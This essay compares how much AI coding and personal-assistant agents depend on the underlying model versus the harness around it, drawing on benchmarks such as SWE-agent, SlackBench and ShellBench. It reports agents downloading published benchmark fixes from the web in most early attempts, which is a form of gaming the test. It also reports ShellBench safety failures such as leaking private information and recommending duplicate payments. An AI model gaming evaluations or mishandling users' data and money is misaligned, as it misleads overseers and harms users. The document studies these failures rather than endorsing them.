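In this harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 percent of the problems and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8 percent, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0 percent on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, and Vals AI stopped testing new models because the scores had nearly reached the maximum. The lowest score on the page, also in mini-SWE-agent, is 7.8 percent. The companies' own harnesses were more elaborate but did no better with the same models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 percent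 in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 percent in OpenAI's Codex.

Some of these scores may be too high, because the solutions to the problems are public. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), agents could use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71 percent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. DeepSeek V4 Flash then solved 22 of the 45 hardest problems in mini-SWE-agent, whereas Vals AI's percentages for the same release correspond to 40. Differences in other settings could explain part of this gap. But the simple loop still worked offline with a strong model, as Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest problems and 93.1 percent of 391 others.

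A minimal harness can still be wrong for a task. *AutoLab*, a 2026 benchmark, gave four models long optimization problems, in which an agent should keep improving a program that already works. The models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness suited to tasks that end when a bug is fixed, and they tended to submit their work too early. *AutoLab* therefore added instructions to persist.

### The same model with a better interface

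Two years before these results, the same research group had tried improving the software around the model instead. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models, like human programmers, need software designed for them. A plain command line can return thousands of lines from a search and gives no warning when an edit breaks a file. Their agent had a search command that returned at most 50 results, a viewer that showed 100 lines of a file at a time, and an edit command that rejected changes with certain errors and prompted the model to try again.

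With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0 percent of 300 problems, compared with 11.0 percent for the same model with a plain command line. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Full history, instead of shortening older results | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
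| Search shows results one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

Adding tools to a harness can harm an agent's performance. The agent did worse with the search that showed one result at a time than with no special search commands. The model tended to go through every result, which could use up its budget or context window. People use this kind of search without trouble because they stop when the results look unpromising.

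The redesign raised the number of solved problems by nearly two thirds, which supports the view that the limits lay in the software around the model. But GPT-4 Turbo still failed on 82 percent of the problems. Later models solved most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, an overlapping but easier set, without the special commands. The developers now say on PyPI that much of SWE-agent's interface is no longer necessary because the models have improved.

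However, interfaces can still matter in late 2026. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about research projects, with the answers spread across about 3,000 Slack messages, 14 code repositories and nine documents. One question is when two collaborators last met. An agent may find a meeting mentioned in one channel and miss a later meeting mentioned elsewhere.

Most agents used the Slack messages through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Li and colleagues also gave seven models the same messages as ordinary files, which the agents could read from the command line. The harness for each model stayed the same. Five of the results were:

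| Model and harness | Through MCP | As files | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini in Codex | 27.0% | 43.1% | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 45.5% | 59.9% | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 45.9% | 54.8% | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 56.5% | 59.6% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 72.7% | 73.7% | 1.0 |

The average gain across the seven models was 7.85 points. With MCP, half of the agents' tool calls were searches, and the message search returned a lot of technical data with each message. With files, most calls read messages directly, so the agents saw more of each conversation. Using files also cut the cost of running Claude Opus 5.5 by 54 percent.

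These results don't show that MCP is always worse than files. The researchers wrote their own imitation of Slack's MCP tools, and agents did slightly better with the official ones in a smaller comparison. The overall score also gives equal weight to four categories, one of which has only 20 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 improved only in that category and did slightly worse in the other three, so its one-point gain means little. GPT-5.5 improved by at least nine points in every category, so the way it got the messages clearly mattered for that model.

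### ShellBench: twelve models in five harnesses

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) varied both the model and the software around it to compare their effects directly. It used 100 everyday tasks based on patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants. In a typical task, the agent gets a short request and a workspace with nearly 200 files, such as emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages, some of them out of date.

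They ran 12 models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. That would make 54,000 runs, but they left out one combination of model and harness, which removed 900. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed for five of the models:

| Model | Average | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw | Pi |
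|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 55.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.4 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9 | 41.9 | 37.4 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 35.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 15.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| All 11 models run in every harness | 44.7 | 42.9 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 45.2 |

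The model averages differ by up to 44 points and the harness averages by only about two. No harness raised GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, above 21.3 percent. Koc and colleagues describe each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + effect of the particular pairing

The model accounted for 95.7 percent of the variation in scores, the harness for 0.4 percent, and the pairing of the two, together with random variation, for 4.0 percent. These shares depend heavily on which models are tested. Including one very weak model makes the choice of model look more important.

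Among the five highest-scoring models, the model's share fell to 65.6 percent and the harness's rose to 16.5 percent. A larger edition of the study covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts, and the scores of its top five models are closer together. These models typically differ by 7.9 points within one harness, while the score of any one of them typically differs by 9.6 points across harnesses. A user who already has one of the best models may therefore gain as much by changing the harness as by changing the model.

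#### Repeated attempts

GPT-6 Astra solved 75.1 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8 percent all three times. If it had the same 62.5 percent chance on every task, like the erratic refund agent described earlier, those figures would be 94.7 and 24.4 percent. If it always succeeded on the same tasks, both would be 62.5 percent. It is somewhat closer to the steady agent, but about a quarter of the tasks ended differently from one attempt to the next. Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of this variation may have come from the grading.

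#### Safety failures

In 15.7 percent of all runs, the agent failed at least one safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of a reply. GPT-6 Astra did so in 9.4 percent of its runs. In one task about freight charges, 40 percent of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Even among the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness requirement, 9.9 percent failed a safety requirement. The choice of harness also made little difference to the rate of safety failures.

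#### How far to trust the grading

GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human graders on 89.9 percent of a sample of 278 individual requirements. It seems to have been too strict more often than too lenient, since the human graders confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. They confirmed just 10 of its 17 fails on safety. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

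The requirements can also make agents look worse than they would seem to a user. One task asks the agent to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that support the choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name all the necessary files. Some safety requirements also count an omission as a failure. In the most extreme case, 79.5 percent of attempts failed a requirement to make sure that somebody would collect a child from school, and this counts answers that never mentioned the child as well as those with a bad plan.

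These problems make the ranking of the harnesses unreliable. Without the requirements about sources and outdated information, Codex moves from fourth place to first. The nonprofit OpenClaw Foundation, which led the study, also develops the OpenClaw harness, though OpenClaw led Pi by only a hundredth of a point. Grading errors of this size are far too small to explain the gap between the strongest and weakest models.

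### When a harness suits one model and not another

One harness can look better than another by luck, so Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with that of rerunning the same agent. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest SWE-bench problems. Changing the harness typically changed the outcome on 13 percent of the problems, and so did rerunning the same agent. On a larger set of problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

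Some pairs of model and software were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. Some of its replies reached the length limit, and OpenCode didn't let the model continue them. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems.

Other tests have found much larger differences. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 63 difficult command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands but only 19 in another called Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi. Claude would therefore look better than GPT in a test that used only OpenHands, but much worse in one that used only Pi.

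The run records help explain why the results differ. Pi sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes leaves the agent waiting until the task's time runs out. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits, so it was less exposed to this problem. Kimi K3 often left out a required argument when it edited a file. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs for this reason. In one of them, Kimi had designed a solution but hadn't yet written any code, and the same design passed in two other harnesses.

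It is hard to say whether the model or the harness caused that failure. Kimi wrote the bad call, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi could correct it. A change to either one could have prevented the failure. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in a share e of its runs, and the harness helps it recover from a share c of them. The share of runs lost to this mistake is then

e × (1 − c)

If e is 20 percent, raising c from zero to one half saves 10 runs in 100. If e is 2 percent, the same improvement saves only 1. A feature that was valuable for GPT-4 Turbo can therefore make little difference as models improve, even though it works as well as before.

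Very small models can depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Even with the largest of these models, the other four harnesses scored 0.075 to 0.819 below the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. In a typical failure, the run ended normally without producing any files, which a harness can catch by checking for them. Larger models can depend on the harness too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of a small set of programming problems in SWE-agent and 34 percent in a general-purpose harness.

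### Models trained inside harnesses

The model and the harness are less separate than the comparison so far suggests, because companies now train models by having them carry out tasks in a harness. The models learn to write commands, respond to errors and keep going until the work is done. GPT-4 had no such training when AutoGPT first used it.

Some of what the software once supplied has moved into the model. Early harnesses had to prompt models to reason step by step and to write tool calls the software could parse, and later models learned to do both in training. A 2026 model that succeeds in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, may have been trained in many similar tool-use loops. Its success suggests that a good model needs little help from a harness while it is working, but not that harnesses contributed little to its training.

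Training can also make a model depend on one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which reinforcement learning inside a harness improved a Qwen model by 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own harness. One plausible reason is that the model was already well adapted to Qwen Code.

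*PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports scores that might reflect such a fit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 percent in Claude Code and 69.8 percent in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78 and 79 percent in all four harnesses tested. But a company can also adapt its harness to its model, so the scores alone don't show which one changed to suit the other.

A company's own harness also isn't always the best choice for its model. In the tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did not get its highest score in Codex on any of the three benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest in Claude Code on two of them and in OpenHands on the third. If training inside a harness were the whole explanation, each model should have scored highest in its own company's harness.

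The evidence still suggests that the model was the main limit on whole tasks in 2023. A redesigned interface raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by seven points, while better models in a plain loop went from solving about half of the problems to nearly all of them. But simple software changes could have fixed several specific failures, such as AutoGPT opening the same page twice, without changing the model.

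### Workflows and agents

When a model can't be trusted to choose its own steps, a programmer can choose them instead. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (credited to Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in Willison's piece of the same title) distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use.

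A shop could handle refund requests with a workflow or an agent. In the workflow, the program always looks up the order, has a model classify the complaint, and then checks the amount against a limit. It sends small refunds to the payment system and large ones to an employee. The model can misclassify a complaint, but it can't skip the limit check. An agent with the same tools could decide to read earlier messages from the customer or contact the delivery company. This would help with an unusual case, but the agent could also issue the refund before checking the order.

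Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. It also advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, which may be a single model call. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound.

Whether a model should choose its own steps or follow a fixed sequence depends partly on the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2 percent of programming problems in SWE-agent and 38.8 percent in Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. GPT-4o evidently did better with fewer decisions to make. Claude Opus 4.5 later solved about 77 percent in loops where it made those decisions itself. A fixed sequence can make up for a weak model, but the programmer has to know the right sequence beforehand.

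### What became of the products

LangChain and AutoGPT both moved toward workflows. In *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* (2024), Sequoia Capital wrote that AutoGPT had been "too general and unconstrained" to do useful things reliably. The article draws on an interview with LangChain's founder, Harrison Chase, and recommends a middle course in which the model makes many of the decisions, but the software tracks the current state and limits what can happen next.

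LangChain built LangGraph for this. The programmer defines a graph in which each node is a step and each connection is a permitted move to another step. A record of the task passes from step to step and changes along the way. In the refund example, no connection would lead from a new complaint straight to the payment system. This brings back two features of the older rule-based agents, an explicit state and conditions on actions, while leaving the model to handle the customer's wording.

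Chase expected models to do more of the general reasoning, but thought software would still be needed for the rules of a particular job or company. The success of mini-SWE-agent supports the first part of his prediction. The second part is also plausible, because even a better model can't apply a shop's refund limit unless somebody supplies it.

AutoGPT became a workflow builder. Users connect ready-made blocks, such as one that fetches a page and one that has a model summarize it, so they set much of the sequence before the program starts. This design is a reasonable response to the failures of 2023, whether the model or the software around it caused them, because a fixed sequence requires less of the model and gives the software more control.

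ChatGPT plugins ended for reasons that fit neither hypothesis well. OpenAI closed them in 2024, after introducing custom versions of ChatGPT that could also call outside services. In 2023, Interconnects guessed that the technology worked fairly well and that the obstacle was commercial, because companies were reluctant to send their data to OpenAI and to accept large numbers of strange requests from its model. A better model or better software around it might have reduced the strange requests, but companies would still have had to send their data to OpenAI.

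OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, revived the open-ended agent in 2026. As with AutoGPT, the user describes what they want and the model works out the steps. ShellBench suggests how much this approach now depends on the model. Running in OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.4 percent of attempts at everyday tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed 20.3 percent. Astra also failed a safety requirement in about one in ten OpenClaw runs, so a user who gives the agent access to email and payments needs some other safeguard against those failures.
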